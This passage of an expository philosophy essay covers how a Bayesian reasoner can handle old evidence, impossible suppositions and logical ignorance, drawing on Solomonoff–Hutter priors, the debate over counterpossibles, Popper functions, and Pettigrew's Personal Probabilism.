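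Their solution is to treat each new theory as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the reasoner herself did. The theory's credence when she adds it then equals its starting credence, so old evidence neither raises nor lowers it. They prove that, with this change, her predictions of the next observation converge to the right ones once the true theory is on her list.

The change causes little trouble for the food inspector. Her credence in contaminated strips would stay at 1/3 after the first five tests, but three more positives would raise it to about 0.98. The change causes more trouble for relativity, since physicists in 1915 would have had to ignore the evidence from Mercury's orbit and wait for the eclipse.

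### Paying for every bit

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, has a way to penalize Dr. Bad without ignoring old evidence. It uses a starting credence that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. Write each theory as a computer program that produces its predictions, and let K(H) be the length in bits of the shortest program for H. The starting credence in H is then

2^(−K(H)).

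Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting credence. This credence depends only on the theory, so a physicist doesn't have to imagine what she would have thought if she hadn't known about Mercury. Every computable theory starts with a credence above 0.

Suppose that a theorist copies ten bits of data into a theory. The program becomes ten bits longer, so its starting credence falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but the theory now gives those bits probability 1. If the original theory treated them as coin tosses, it gave them a probability of 1/1,024, so the fit also improves by a factor of 1,024 and the theorist gains nothing. If the original theory gave each bit a probability of 0.9, it gave all ten about 0.35. Copying them then improves the fit by a factor of only 2.9, so the new theory's credence ends up lower than the original's by a factor of about 357. In general,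 copying k bits lowers the starting credence by a factor of 2^k and improves the fit by at most 2^k, unless the original theory predicted those bits worse than coin tosses would.

Mercury fits this example well because the anomaly's invented probability under Newton's theory, 0.001, is close to 1/1,024. Someone could patch Newton's theory with a ten-bit note stating the observed figure. We can also assume, for illustration, that relativity needs a program five bits longer than Newton's.

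| Theory | Starting credence relative to Newton's | Probability of the anomaly | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Newton with a ten-bit note | 0.00098 | 1 | 0.00098 |
| Relativity | 0.031 | 1 | 0.031 |

The note barely changes the credence in Newton's theory. Relativity gets about 94% of the credence among the three because it entails the anomaly without a note. Dr. Bad's list of orbits can match the credence of a theory on which the orbits are pure noise, but it gets less than any theory that produces the same figures from a much shorter program.

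The coin example went wrong because the new theory's starting credence was too high. A credence of 1/1,000 accounts for about ten bits of information, but the theory contained twenty. If it had started at about one in a million, which accounts for all twenty bits, it could at best have become as probable as the fair-coin theory.

### Where the penalty fails

Hutter's method requires every computable theory to be on the list from the beginning. No real physicist can have such a list, and no program can calculate K(H) for every theory. Hutter acknowledges this and treats the method as a standard that practical methods can approximate. A physicist who has just heard of relativity could still use a rough estimate of its length to set the starting credence that Wenmackers and Romeijn ask for. But Demski objects that assuming all hypotheses were there from the start avoids the original question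 of how someone who can consider only a few theories at a time should add new ones.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts K(H) by a limited amount, however complex the theory is, but a shift of ten bits would reverse the result in the Mercury table. Hutter admits that predictions from short sequences of data can be arbitrary for this reason. One of his remedies is to measure the length of a theory given everything scientists already know. But if that knowledge includes Mercury's orbit, a program can copy the figure from it, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The physicist would first have to remove the orbit from her background knowledge, which was Howson's difficulty. Hutter's other remedy avoids this by treating all past knowledge as data that the theories have to predict.

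The penalty also fails for mathematical sequences such as the primes, because a short program can calculate them without any new insight.

It can't be applied to people either. Demski gives the example of Manifold Markets, a website where users bet on future events. If the site gave points for old questions, a newcomer could claim that he would have answered all of them correctly, and overtake users who had taken real risks. Nobody can check his claim by measuring how many bits it takes to describe him. The neutral treatment of the past seemed too strict for relativity, but it is more reasonable for forecasters. Sterkenburg and de Heide borrowed it from research on combining expert forecasts, where a newcomer joins as if he had agreed with the group's combined forecast on every earlier question.

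## What follows from an impossible supposition

The mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false had good reason to mention non-modular elliptic curves, because Ken Ribet had proved the link seven years earlier. Her answer still seems better than "the square root of 2 is rational", which Garrabrant and colleagues give as an example of an answer that classical logic has allowed since Wiles's proof. Philosophers have mostly discussed such cases as counterfactuals, sentences of the form "if A were true, C would be true". When A is impossible, they call the sentence a counterpossible.

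### Nearest possible worlds

The standard account of counterfactuals, from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. For example, "If it hadn't snowed last night, John's train wouldn't have been late" is true if the train is on time in all the worlds where it didn't snow but which otherwise resemble ours as closely as possible. The sentence is false if the train is late in some of those worlds, perhaps because the driver is ill there too. Which resemblances matter depends on the context.

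Now take "If Fermat's last theorem were false, 1 would equal 2". The theorem is true in every possible world, so there are no nearest worlds where it is false. A counterfactual is false only if C fails in one of the nearest worlds where A is true, so this one can't be false. "If Fermat's last theorem were false, 1 would not equal 2" can't be false either, for the same reason. The view that every counterpossible is true is called vacuism because, on this view, these sentences are vacuously true, like "every unicorn is gentle".

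In 1997, Daniel Nolan gave the now-standard counterexample to vacuism. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved that this is impossible. Nolan considered the claim that if Hobbes had done it in secret, it would have mattered to sick children in the South American mountains. This claim is true under vacuism, but it seems plainly false, since the children wouldn't have known about it and had more urgent worries.

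### The case for vacuism

Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that vacuism follows from assumptions that are hard to give up:

1. Whether "if A were true, C would be true" holds depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and on which of those also make C true.
2. If no possible world makes A true, then none makes both A and C true. All counterpossibles are therefore alike in the only respect that matters, so they are all true or all false.
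3. "If A were true, A would be true" is always true.
4. So every counterpossible is true.

Lewis had a shorter argument for suppositions that contradict themselves. If B would be true on the supposition A, and B logically implies C, people conclude that C would also be true on that supposition. A contradiction would be true on the supposition of itself, and it logically implies everything, so everything would be true on that supposition.

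Another argument uses the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", which both refer to Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus by staying on course, it would have hit Phosphorus, because the sentence is about the planet, not its name. But critics of vacuism want "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" to be true and "If Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus" to be false, though the two sentences differ only in which name they use for Venus. Williamson finds it implausible that names should matter only when the supposition is impossible.

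Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, accept these consequences. They reject the first assumption of the main argument, and they allow deduction inside a supposition and the swapping of names only when the supposition is possible. The rocket argument then needs the extra premise that the rocket could have stayed on course, which nobody doubts. All the usual reasoning about possible suppositions still holds, so their view is somewhat less simple but keeps every ordinary conclusion.

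Williamson, a vacuist, points out that a true sentence can still be useless in a proof. On his view, "If Fermat's last theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" was true all along, but Wiles couldn't have shortened his proof by citing it, because nobody could know it without first knowing the theorem. Mathematicians already knew the conditional about elliptic curves in 1993, because Ribet had proved it independently of the theorem.

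This explanation no longer works after the proof, when a vacuist knows both. One could add that asserting the conditional about 2 + 2 would mislead listeners, who would expect some special connection between the theorem and that sum. But Williamson needs a different explanation for why a mathematician thinking alone, with nobody to mislead, still finds one answer better than the other.

### A shortcut that may mislead

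Williamson suggests that people judge conditionals with a mental shortcut, which he calls the suppositional procedure. To judge "if A, then C", they suppose A, judge C on that supposition, and give the conditional the same verdict. In Nolan's example, they imagine Hobbes doing geometry in his room and notice that the children wouldn't care. So they accept that the children would not have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle, and reject the claim that they would have. They never use the fact that squaring the circle is impossible.

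On this account, the shortcut works well for possible suppositions and fails for impossible ones. It is easy to make a similar mistake with "Every shirt that is both red and not red all over is green". Most logicians count this sentence as true because there are no such shirts, though it sounds false. Williamson also argues that the shortcut can't be right in every case. Some sentences are so absurd that we would reject them on any supposition, including the supposition that they are true. If we followed the shortcut for such a sentence, we would reject "if this were true, it would be true", which is a logical truth.

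In his 2020 book *Suppose and Tell*, Williamson extends this strategy to ordinary "if" sentences. He defends the view that "if A, then C" is true whenever A is false or C is true, which makes "If Paris is in Spain, snow is black" true. In a review of the book, Willer calls this view notorious for how badly it fits the way people use "if". Williamson blames the bad fit on the suppositional procedure.

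The dispute affects how much philosophers can rely on examples. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, explains the worry that a shortcut produces errors so quickly that they feel as obvious as correct judgements. A philosopher who builds a theory to match every judgement may be fitting it to errors, much as Dr. Bad fitted his theory of gravity to every recorded orbit. But Torza also thinks the shortcut creates a problem for Williamson, who combines it with the claim that counterfactuals can define what is necessary.

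Other critics doubt that the shortcut explains the judgements. Berto and colleagues question the last step in the Hobbes example, where someone accepts one conditional and therefore rejects its opposite. They point out that "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both seem true. With the endings "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday", both seem false. A rule of accepting one and rejecting the other predicts neither result. The full suppositional procedure does better with the first pair, because someone who supposes a contradiction can accept both halves of it. It is less clear why the second pair should seem false, since the supposition gives no reason to reject either ending.

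In *Suppositional Attitudes and the Reliability of Heuristics for Assessing Conditionals*, Salerno argues that the procedure looks inconsistent only because of how Williamson understands rejecting something on a supposition. On another natural understanding, Williamson's proofs of inconsistency fail. In *Conditionals, Supposition, and Euthyphro*, Nolan (2022) explores the possibility that Williamson has the order backwards, and that people use conditionals they already accept to work out what follows from a supposition. If so, a mathematician who supposes Fermat's last theorem false thinks of elliptic curves because she already accepts Ribet's conditional.

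Williamson cites psychological evidence that people judge conditionals by supposing their antecedents. But this evidence concerns how people reach their verdict about Hobbes, and it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. The main reason for calling the verdict an error is still the theoretical case for vacuism.

### If we could solve an unsolvable problem

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, looks for evidence against vacuism that doesn't depend on ordinary people's intuitions. He finds it in computability theory, which studies the problems that algorithms can solve. A problem is algorithmically decidable if some mechanical procedure answers every question in it correctly after finitely many steps. None of these three problems is decidable:

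- The halting problem: will a given program eventually stop on a given input?
- The validity problem: is a given sentence of predicate logic, the logic of "every" and "some", logically valid?
- Arithmetical truth: is a given sentence about whole numbers true?

Jenny argues that these problems couldn't have been decidable. Algorithms are abstract objects, so if no algorithm for a problem exists, none could have existed. Yet mathematicians compare undecidable problems by asking what would follow if one of them were decidable. Martin Davis's 1958 textbook introduces the subject with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" Mathematicians accept the first of these conditionals and reject the second:

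- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too.

Their proofs use an oracle machine, an imaginary computer with a device that correctly answers any question about one chosen problem. For any program and input, one can write a sentence of logic that is valid exactly when the program halts on that input. A machine with an oracle for validity can therefore solve the halting problem by writing the sentence and consulting the oracle. But no machine with that oracle can decide arithmetical truth. If vacuism is correct and we take the textbooks literally, both conditionals are true, and all undecidable problems are equally hard.

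A vacuist can reply that mathematicians mean something else by these sentences. One suggestion is that they mean "necessarily, either the validity problem is undecidable or the halting problem is decidable". A conditional of this kind stays true whatever we add to its supposition. But mathematicians accept that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable and arithmetical truth would not be. That conditional becomes false if we add to its supposition that arithmetical truth is decidable.

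Another suggestion is to replace the impossible algorithm with a machine that could exist under different laws of physics. A "Zeus machine" takes one minute to complete its first step and half as long for each step after that as for the previous one, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could settle the validity problem by listing every valid sentence and checking whether a given sentence appears. But it is too powerful to reproduce the mathematicians' comparisons. For some pairs of problems, an oracle for either one would not help to decide the other, yet a Zeus machine could decide both.

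The best paraphrase is that some algorithm could decide the halting problem if it had complete information about the validity problem. This supposes only that the information is available, which is possible. Jenny grants that the paraphrase sorts every case correctly, but objects that Hartley Rogers, in the 1967 textbook that trained a generation of mathematicians, relies on readers understanding the counterfactual version first. Rogers describes a narrower way of using one problem to solve another and rejects it because it excludes cases that should count.

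That is good evidence about how people learn the subject, but a vacuist can treat the counterfactuals as a teaching aid and leave every theorem unchanged. Jenny's example is still harder to dismiss than Nolan's, because the people who distinguish these conditionals are experts who can prove which ones to accept.

### Worlds where logic fails

Most critics of vacuism keep the idea of nearest worlds and add impossible worlds, which are representations of how things could not be. In the version Berto and colleagues use, each impossible world has a list of the sentences that are true there. The list doesn't have to obey any logical rules, so "A and B" can be on it when A is not. A counterfactual is true if C is true in all the relevant worlds, possible or impossible, where A is true. If Hobbes secretly squares the circle in the nearest impossible worlds and the children there don't care, Nolan's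 sentence is false, as it seems to be.

To protect ordinary counterfactuals, Berto and colleagues require that, from a possible world, every possible world is nearer than any impossible one. Someone evaluating the sentence about John's train therefore never has to consider a world where 1 equals 2.

It is much harder to say which impossible worlds are nearest to ours. In 2013, Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno proposed that the nearer of two worlds is the one with fewer sentences that conflict with the background facts the speakers hold fixed. If the worlds tie, the nearer one is the one that preserves more of the relevant implications that a speaker could know by reasoning alone. Williamson objects that such counts are unlikely to help when both worlds contain infinitely many sentences. He also thinks the rule is a patchwork, because nearness between possible worlds depends on facts about those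 worlds, while this rule depends partly on what a speaker can work out.

The Fermat example shows the difficulty without any infinite counts. These three claims can't all be true:

- Fermat's last theorem is false.
- If it is false, there is a non-modular elliptic curve of a certain kind.
- Every elliptic curve of that kind is modular.

In 1993, the second claim was Ribet's theorem and the third was a conjecture. Anyone who supposed that Fermat's last theorem was false would naturally give up the conjecture and conclude that there was a non-modular curve. But Wiles then proved Fermat's last theorem by proving the third claim. Both claims are now theorems, so someone who supposes the first has to give up one of them, and logic doesn't determine which. They can still conclude that there is a non-modular curve, but only if they keep Ribet's theorem and give up Wiles's result.

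The physicist who tried to set aside Mercury's anomaly had a similar choice. She had to stop believing either that Newcomb had reported it or that his calculation was right. In the Fermat case, the familiar answer keeps Ribet's theorem, perhaps because people who ask the question want to know what Fermat's theorem is connected to. That seems a sensible reason, but it depends on the purpose of the question, not on any general measure of distance between impossible worlds.

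Jenny gets a measure from mathematics instead. Computability theorists rank undecidable problems by whether a solution to one would help solve another. In the nearest of Jenny's worlds where the validity problem is decidable, the only decidable problems are those that a machine with an oracle for validity could solve. These include the halting problem but not arithmetical truth, so his model gives the right verdict on both conditionals. The model keeps ordinary logic inside each world, and it still counts as true every conditional that supposes an outright contradiction. It also depends on a ranking that mathematicians had already built, and no such ranking exists for theorems about elliptic curves or for Hobbes's geometry.

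### Why proofs by contradiction don't decide the matter

Williamson finds his strongest evidence in proofs by contradiction, which refute a claim by deriving something absurd from it. One such proof shows that there is no largest prime number.

Suppose that 5 were the largest prime. Multiplying the whole numbers from 1 to 5 gives 120, and adding 1 gives 121. Dividing 121 by 2, 3 or 5 leaves a remainder of 1. These would be the only primes, so no smaller prime would divide 121, and 121 would be prime. But 121 is greater than 5, so it would also be composite. (In fact it is 11 × 11.) The same steps work for any supposed largest prime p, using the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p, plus 1.

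The argument establishes the counterpossible "If 5 were the largest prime, 121 would be both prime and composite". Williamson thinks his opponents have trouble accepting it. To make some counterpossibles false, they need impossible worlds where the usual consequences of a supposition don't hold. But then 121 might be merely composite in the nearest world where 5 is the largest prime. He says that Brogaard and Salerno made this kind of objection to a simpler argument of his, which starts from the supposition that 5 + 7 is 13 and repeatedly subtracts 1 to conclude that 0 would be 1. If that objection is good, he argues, it also defeats the proof about primes.

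Berto and colleagues reply that context determines what people hold fixed. In a proof, mathematicians hold fixed the facts about multiplication and division, and the conclusion about 121 follows. In a debate about whether the numbers come to an end, speakers might hold much less fixed, and could then sensibly say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime. Williamson finds this kind of reply too convenient, because one could use it against almost any deductive argument. He also observes that it is very hard to hear the argument about primes as mistaken.

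Both sides have a point about context, but the proof doesn't depend on who is right. A mathematician only has to validly deduce a contradiction from the supposition and then reject the supposition. Williamson agrees that a mathematician can write all of this without counterfactuals. If she does use them, she needs only the ones she derived, which vacuists count as true and their critics can accept by holding arithmetic fixed. The dispute is about sentences like "If 5 were the largest prime, Hobbes would have become Lord Chancellor", which no proof by contradiction uses.

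### Zero divided by zero

A Bayesian wants to know how confident to be in one claim on the supposition of another, which is a slightly different question from what "would" means. Vacuism might be true and still leave the Bayesian's question open. Williamson mainly discusses counterfactuals about the world rather than about anyone's knowledge of it, and he accepts that a person's credences can depend on how she represents a fact. For example, she can be more confident that Phosphorus will explode tonight than that Hesperus will, though both names refer to Venus. Barbara Vetter, in *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists*, argues that when a counterpossible is not vacuous, people are reading it epistemically.

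Suppose that in 1993 a mathematician had a credence of 0.1 that Fermat's last theorem was false. She had checked Ribet's argument but allowed a small chance of a mistake, so 0.098 of that credence also went to the existence of a non-modular curve. (The numbers are invented.) The ratio formula gives her conditional credence in the curve:

0.098 / 0.1 = 0.98.

After Wiles's proof, her credence in both claims is 0, and the formula gives 0/0. This is undefined because the ratio x would have to satisfy x × 0 = 0, and every number does. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer 0.98 to any other answer.

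The ratio formula also fails for some suppositions that are possible. A point chosen at random on the surface of a sphere such as the Earth has a 0 chance of lying exactly on the equator, because a line has no area. Yet if the point is on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. Alan Hájek used this example in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) to argue that the ratio formula can't be the definition of conditional probability. He recommended treating conditional probability as the basic notion and ordinary probability as a special case.

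Karl Popper had already worked out rules for doing this, and functions that obey them are called Popper functions. In simplified form, the rules are:

- P(B|B) = 1.
- P(A and B|C) = P(A|C) × P(B|A and C).
- On any supposition B, the credences P(A|B) either obey the ordinary probability axioms or are all equal to 1.

A person's ordinary credence in A is her credence in A given a tautology. If B has a credence above 0, the second rule then gives the ratio formula. If B has credence 0, the rule reduces to 0 = 0 × P(A|B), which any value of P(A|B) satisfies, so P(A|B) can be 1/2 for the point on the equator. Joyce relies on functions of this kind to let someone who is certain of E have a credence in H given not E.

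Let C be the contradiction "the theorem is both true and false". By the first rule, P(C|C) = 1. C implies every claim A, so P(A|C) is at least P(C|C) and must also be 1. The same goes for P(not A|C). These two credences add up to 2, which the ordinary axioms forbid, so by the last rule C has to be one of the suppositions on which everything gets credence 1. Popper functions thus give every claim credence 1 on a contradiction, just as vacuists hold that every claim would be true if a contradiction were. Williamson would rather leave such credences undefined, and he calls giving up the standard rules to allow them "a fool's bargain".

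### Before and after the proof

Whether Popper functions help with Fermat depends on how much mathematics they include. If the mathematician takes every truth of arithmetic for granted on every supposition, then "Fermat's last theorem is false" counts as a contradiction, and everything has credence 1 on that supposition, including "1 = 2", as it already did in 1993. But she could take a narrower approach, as Garber did when he compared Bayesian theory to a calculator for particular problems. She would then list only a few possibilities and require them to obey the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

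One way to build a Popper function is to keep two sets of credences, using the second only for suppositions that have credence 0 in the first. After the proof, she could scale up her old credences in the theorem's falsehood to make the second set:

| Possibility | Credence in 1993 | First set after the proof | Second set after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem true | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Theorem false, non-modular curve exists | 0.098 | 0 | 0.98 |
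| Theorem false, no such curve | 0.002 | 0 | 0.02 |

She is now certain of the theorem, but if she supposes it is false, her credence that a non-modular curve exists is still 0.98. If 1 and 2 are different numbers in all three possibilities, her credence in "1 = 2" on the same supposition is 0. This matches the answer that Garrabrant and colleagues find more reasonable.

Impossible suppositions therefore differ in ways that the single word "impossible" hides:

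| Supposition | Ratio formula for the curve | Popper function for the curve |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is false, before anyone has refuted this | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The theorem is false, after the proof | 0/0 | 0.98, if she keeps her old ratio |
| The theorem is both true and false | 0/0 | 1, as for every other claim |

Before the proof, an ordinary conditional credence is enough, as long as the reasoner is allowed to be unsure about mathematics. People usually reason towards a contradiction at this stage. Someone who explicitly supposes that the theorem is both true and false has said little about which parts of logic she wants to keep, and it is unclear whether there is a better answer in this case. Jenny accepts that everything follows from such a supposition, while Berto and colleagues deny, for example, that it would follow that today is Tuesday.

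The refuted supposition is the difficult one, because it has a sensible answer that she can no longer get from her present ordinary credences. Popper's rules allow her to keep the ratio from 1993, but they also allow her to put 0.02 on the curve and 0.98 on its absence, which amounts to keeping Wiles's result and giving up Ribet's. A student who learned both theorems in the same lecture has no ratio from 1993 to keep. She has to decide how plausible each result would be if she didn't take both for granted, much as a physicist who had always known about Mercury had to decide how plausible relativity was without that evidence. To consider more than three possibilities, she also has to decide how much of arithmetic still holds where the theorem is false, as does anyone who spreads credence over impossible worlds.

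## Giving credence to logically impossible states

Before Ribet proved the link between elliptic curves and Fermat's last theorem in 1986, a mathematician could reasonably think that the curves might all be modular and the theorem still false. That combination is impossible, so a coherent reasoner would have given it credence 0. The most direct way to allow for the mathematician's ignorance is to include the combination among her possibilities, give it some credence, and remove it when someone shows that it can't happen.

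Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) takes this approach. Leonard Savage had noticed that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking instead ties coherence to what a person knows how to infer, so she must be certain of a logical truth only once she has worked it out. I. J. Good proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and Haim Gaifman loosened the requirement in 2004 by confining a person's logical reasoning at any one time to a restricted language.

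### Which states to count

The Dutch book argument depends on which states we count when we call a set of bets a sure loss. Pettigrew, who develops Hacking's idea, considers several options. If only the actual state counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses being wrong with being unreasonable. If only the logically possible states counted, a person could be irrational because of a theorem she could not yet have known.

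Pettigrew counts the states that are "personally possible" for a reasoner, meaning those she hasn't ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other kind of thinking. For someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of pi, there is one state in which it is a 7 and another in which it isn't. Her credence of 1/10 that it is a 7 is acceptable because no bet at her odds loses in both states, though a bookie who has computed the digit can still take her money.

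Pettigrew's general rule, Personal Probabilism, says that her credences must be a weighted average of the truth values in her personally possible states, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Bruno de Finetti proved that these are exactly the credences that avoid a sure loss across those states. A later theorem gives the same result for accuracy, showing that any other credences are less accurate than some single alternative in every one of those states.

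The rule becomes stricter as a person learns more logic. Suppose she has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B".

| What she has worked out | States left | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Any credences are allowed |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as credible as A and as B, and no more credible than their sum |
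| A and B also can't both be true | 3 | The credence in C is the sum of the other two |

Sinan Dogramaci worries that a rule like this is empty, because any claim might be false in somebody's states. Pettigrew replies that it still constrains each person. For example, he has taught logic for years and has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every state where this fails and must be certain that the implication holds.

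### Crossing off a state

Let p be the claim that the elliptic curves relevant to Fermat's theorem are all modular, and q the theorem itself. Ribet's result means that p entails q. A mathematician who hasn't heard of it might have these credences (the numbers are invented):

| State | Credence before Ribet's proof | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| p and not q | 0.1 | 0 |
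| q and not p | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.44 |

She crosses off "p and not q" and divides the other credences by 0.9. Her credence in p drops from 0.3 to about 0.22, because p now has a consequence that she doubts. Her credence in q rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. Rescaling gives a single answer, whereas Good's rule for logical learning allowed several new credences in a case like this.

Pettigrew defends the rescaling with two arguments. David Lewis showed that if a person plans to respond to what she learns in any other way, a bookie can offer her bets now and later that together lose her money in every state. Ray Briggs and Pettigrew proved a similar result for accuracy. If we add the penalty for her credences before learning to the penalty for her credences afterwards, then for any other plan, some alternative pair of credences and plan has a lower total penalty in every state.

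These arguments also apply when she has no credences in the individual states. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 in p and 0.5 in q but has never considered how likely they are to be true together. Pettigrew's rule, superconditionalization, tells her to update as if she had some set of weights on the states that fits her present credences. But many sets fit, and they lead to different results:

| Weight on "p and not q" | Credence in p afterwards | Credence in q afterwards |
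|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.71 |

All four rows satisfy the rule. A mathematician who learned of Ribet's proof could keep her credence in p or abandon p, and neither argument would count against her.

Treating an entailment as just one state to cross off also leaves the mathematician open to a bet on which she can lose money but can't make any. Suppose she plans to spend a month finding out whether p entails q. If it does, she will cross off "p and not q" and her credence in p will fall from 0.3 to 0.22. If it doesn't, she will cross off nothing and her credence will stay at 0.3. A bookie can charge her 30 cents today for a ticket that pays $1 if p is true, then buy it back at the end of the month at whatever price she then thinks fair. She loses about 8 cents if p entails q and breaks even if it doesn't.

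This happens because crossing off the state represents only the discovery that "p and not q" is false, whereas she has discovered that it is impossible. Pettigrew makes the same point about entailments in general. To represent the discovery fully, her states must also specify whether p entails q, which Garber does by adding the sentence X. Finding that p doesn't entail q then rules out some states too, and if one finding would lower her credence in p, the other must raise it.

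Handling old evidence also requires giving credence to logically impossible states, because a physicist who is certain of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit has no credence left to remove from "relativity is true and there is no anomaly".

### Suppositions before and after a refutation

Impossible states help with counterpossible questions only until someone proves that the states are impossible. Before Ribet's proof, the mathematician can suppose that the curves are all modular and Fermat's theorem is false, because she has a credence of 0.1 in that combination. If she has a credence of 0.09 that the combination is true and the smallest counterexample is too large for any computer to find, then her credence that it is too large, given the supposition, is 0.09 / 0.1, or 0.9. After the proof, both credences drop to 0, so the same calculation gives 0/0, which is undefined.

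Her answers about the simpler supposition that Fermat's theorem is false last longer:

| What she knows | Credence that some relevant curve is non-modular, if the theorem is false |
|---|---|
| Neither proof | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Ribet's proof | 0.44 / 0.44 = 1 |
| Ribet's proof and Wiles's | 0/0 |

Wiles's proof leaves her with only the state "p and q". She could keep the crossed-off states and their old credences on a second list, much as a Popper function can. But the betting and accuracy arguments apply only to states she hasn't ruled out, so they don't constrain this second list.

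### A licence to be lazy

A person could apparently satisfy Personal Probabilism by doing no logic at all, because she would then never rule anything out. Hacking and Pettigrew answer with a theorem that Good published in 1967. It implies that a person who will update by conditionalization should expect free information to improve her later decisions, or at least not make them worse. If getting the information has drawbacks, she should still get it whenever the expected benefit outweighs them.

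Suppose a contest pays $10 for naming the 87,653rd digit of pi. A guess is worth $1 on average and the computed digit is worth $10, so a contestant should compute the digit if doing so costs her less than $9 in time and effort. Otherwise she should guess, as Savage's remark suggests. She has to estimate the benefit before she does the work, which is easy for a digit of pi but much harder for a conjecture whose consequences she can't foresee.

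This answer also lets Pettigrew hold people to different standards. A logic teacher who doubts a simple law is unreasonable because she could check it in seconds, while a first-year student might need an hour. It also explains why he still requires logical omniscience of reasoners with no limits on computation, because logic takes them no effort, though observations may.

### How impossible a state can be

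Neither Hacking's idea nor Pettigrew's settles how badly a state may break the laws of logic. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, shows what follows if any list of sentences counts as a state. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that a card is the queen of hearts, 0.5 that it is a heart and 0.2 that it is red. These credences look hopeless, but four states can produce them:

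| Sentences true in the state | Credence in the state |
|---|---|
| Queen of hearts, heart, red | 0.2 |
| Queen of hearts, heart | 0.3 |
| Queen of hearts | 0.4 |
| None of the three | 0.1 |

The same method works for any other credences in the three sentences. So if all such states are allowed, requiring coherence across them puts no constraint on credences.

It seems natural to exclude blatantly impossible states, such as "it is raining and not raining", and keep subtly impossible ones, such as Fermat's Last Theorem being false. In a letter to the philosopher Graham Priest, David Lewis wrote that he found himself reasoning about "subtly impossible situations" and rejecting suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities, but that he didn't understand how to draw the distinction.

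Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, consider a promising way to separate trivial consequences from remote ones. A consequence is trivial if a person can reach it in at most n applications of some chosen rules of inference, where n is small. Every state must then contain the trivial consequences of whatever is true in it. A person who believes that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is, would then believe that the streets are wet, but she could still fail to believe a remote theorem.

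But the requirement applies again to each new consequence. Let n be 1, and take a state in which "(A and B) and C" is true. One step gives "A and B", so that must also be true in the state. Another step gives A, so A must be true too. A proof with a thousand easy steps works the same way, and the state ends up containing everything the rules can prove from it. Any n of 1 or more therefore leads back to full logical omniscience. Requiring the states to obey a weaker, non-classical logic doesn't help much, because the person is then omniscient about that logic.

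Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), proves a related result for propositional logic. No collection of states can meet all three of these conditions:

- Some of the states are impossible.
- Every state is complete, which means that for each sentence, either it or its negation is true there.
- None of the states is blatantly impossible.

The conditions conflict. Suppose a subtle falsehood is true in some state, and a refutation leads from it to an explicit contradiction by easy steps. If every line of the refutation is true in the state, the state contains the contradiction and is blatantly impossible. If not, the negation of the first untrue line is true, because the state is complete. The state then contains the premises of an easy inference and the negation of its conclusion, which is also blatantly impossible.

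If states don't have to be complete, a state can contain neither the line nor its negation. Such a state avoids the contradiction, but only by leaving out an easy consequence of something true in it. A person who gives some credence to such a state can be less confident of a conclusion than of premises that obviously imply it, which is the kind of failure the restriction was supposed to prevent.

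The same difficulty affects Pettigrew's student, who was checking Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. She has five sentences to consider: p, q, p → q, (p → q) → p, and the law itself. Without any logical constraints, there are 32 possible states. But she knows that a conditional is false exactly when its first part is true and its second false. Applying this rule to p → q leaves 16 states, applying it to (p → q) → p leaves 8, and applying it to the whole law leaves 4. The law is true in all four. So if her credences had to respect the meaning of "if" in all three conditionals, she would have to be certain of the law before she started her truth table.

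Pettigrew considers the general worry that a claim might be true in all of a person's states without her noticing. He replies that this can't happen, because her own thinking rules out the states where the claim is false. To apply this reply to the student, he would have to say that she rules out a state only when she works through its row, not just by understanding "if". That fits what students do, but not his example with A, B and C, where learning that C means "A or B" removes four states at once.

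### Reasoning that takes time

Bjerring and Skipper respond by requiring only that a person be able to infer the easy consequences of her beliefs, not that she already believe them. If someone asks her whether the streets are wet, the question prompts her to make the inference, and her set of beliefs grows slightly. Their model keeps impossible worlds that break even simple logical rules, but adds these transitions between sets of beliefs, each limited to n steps of inference. She can infer nothing if n = 0, and everything that follows from her beliefs if n is unlimited. For values in between, she is competent without being omniscient, because making one inference doesn't mean she has made the next.

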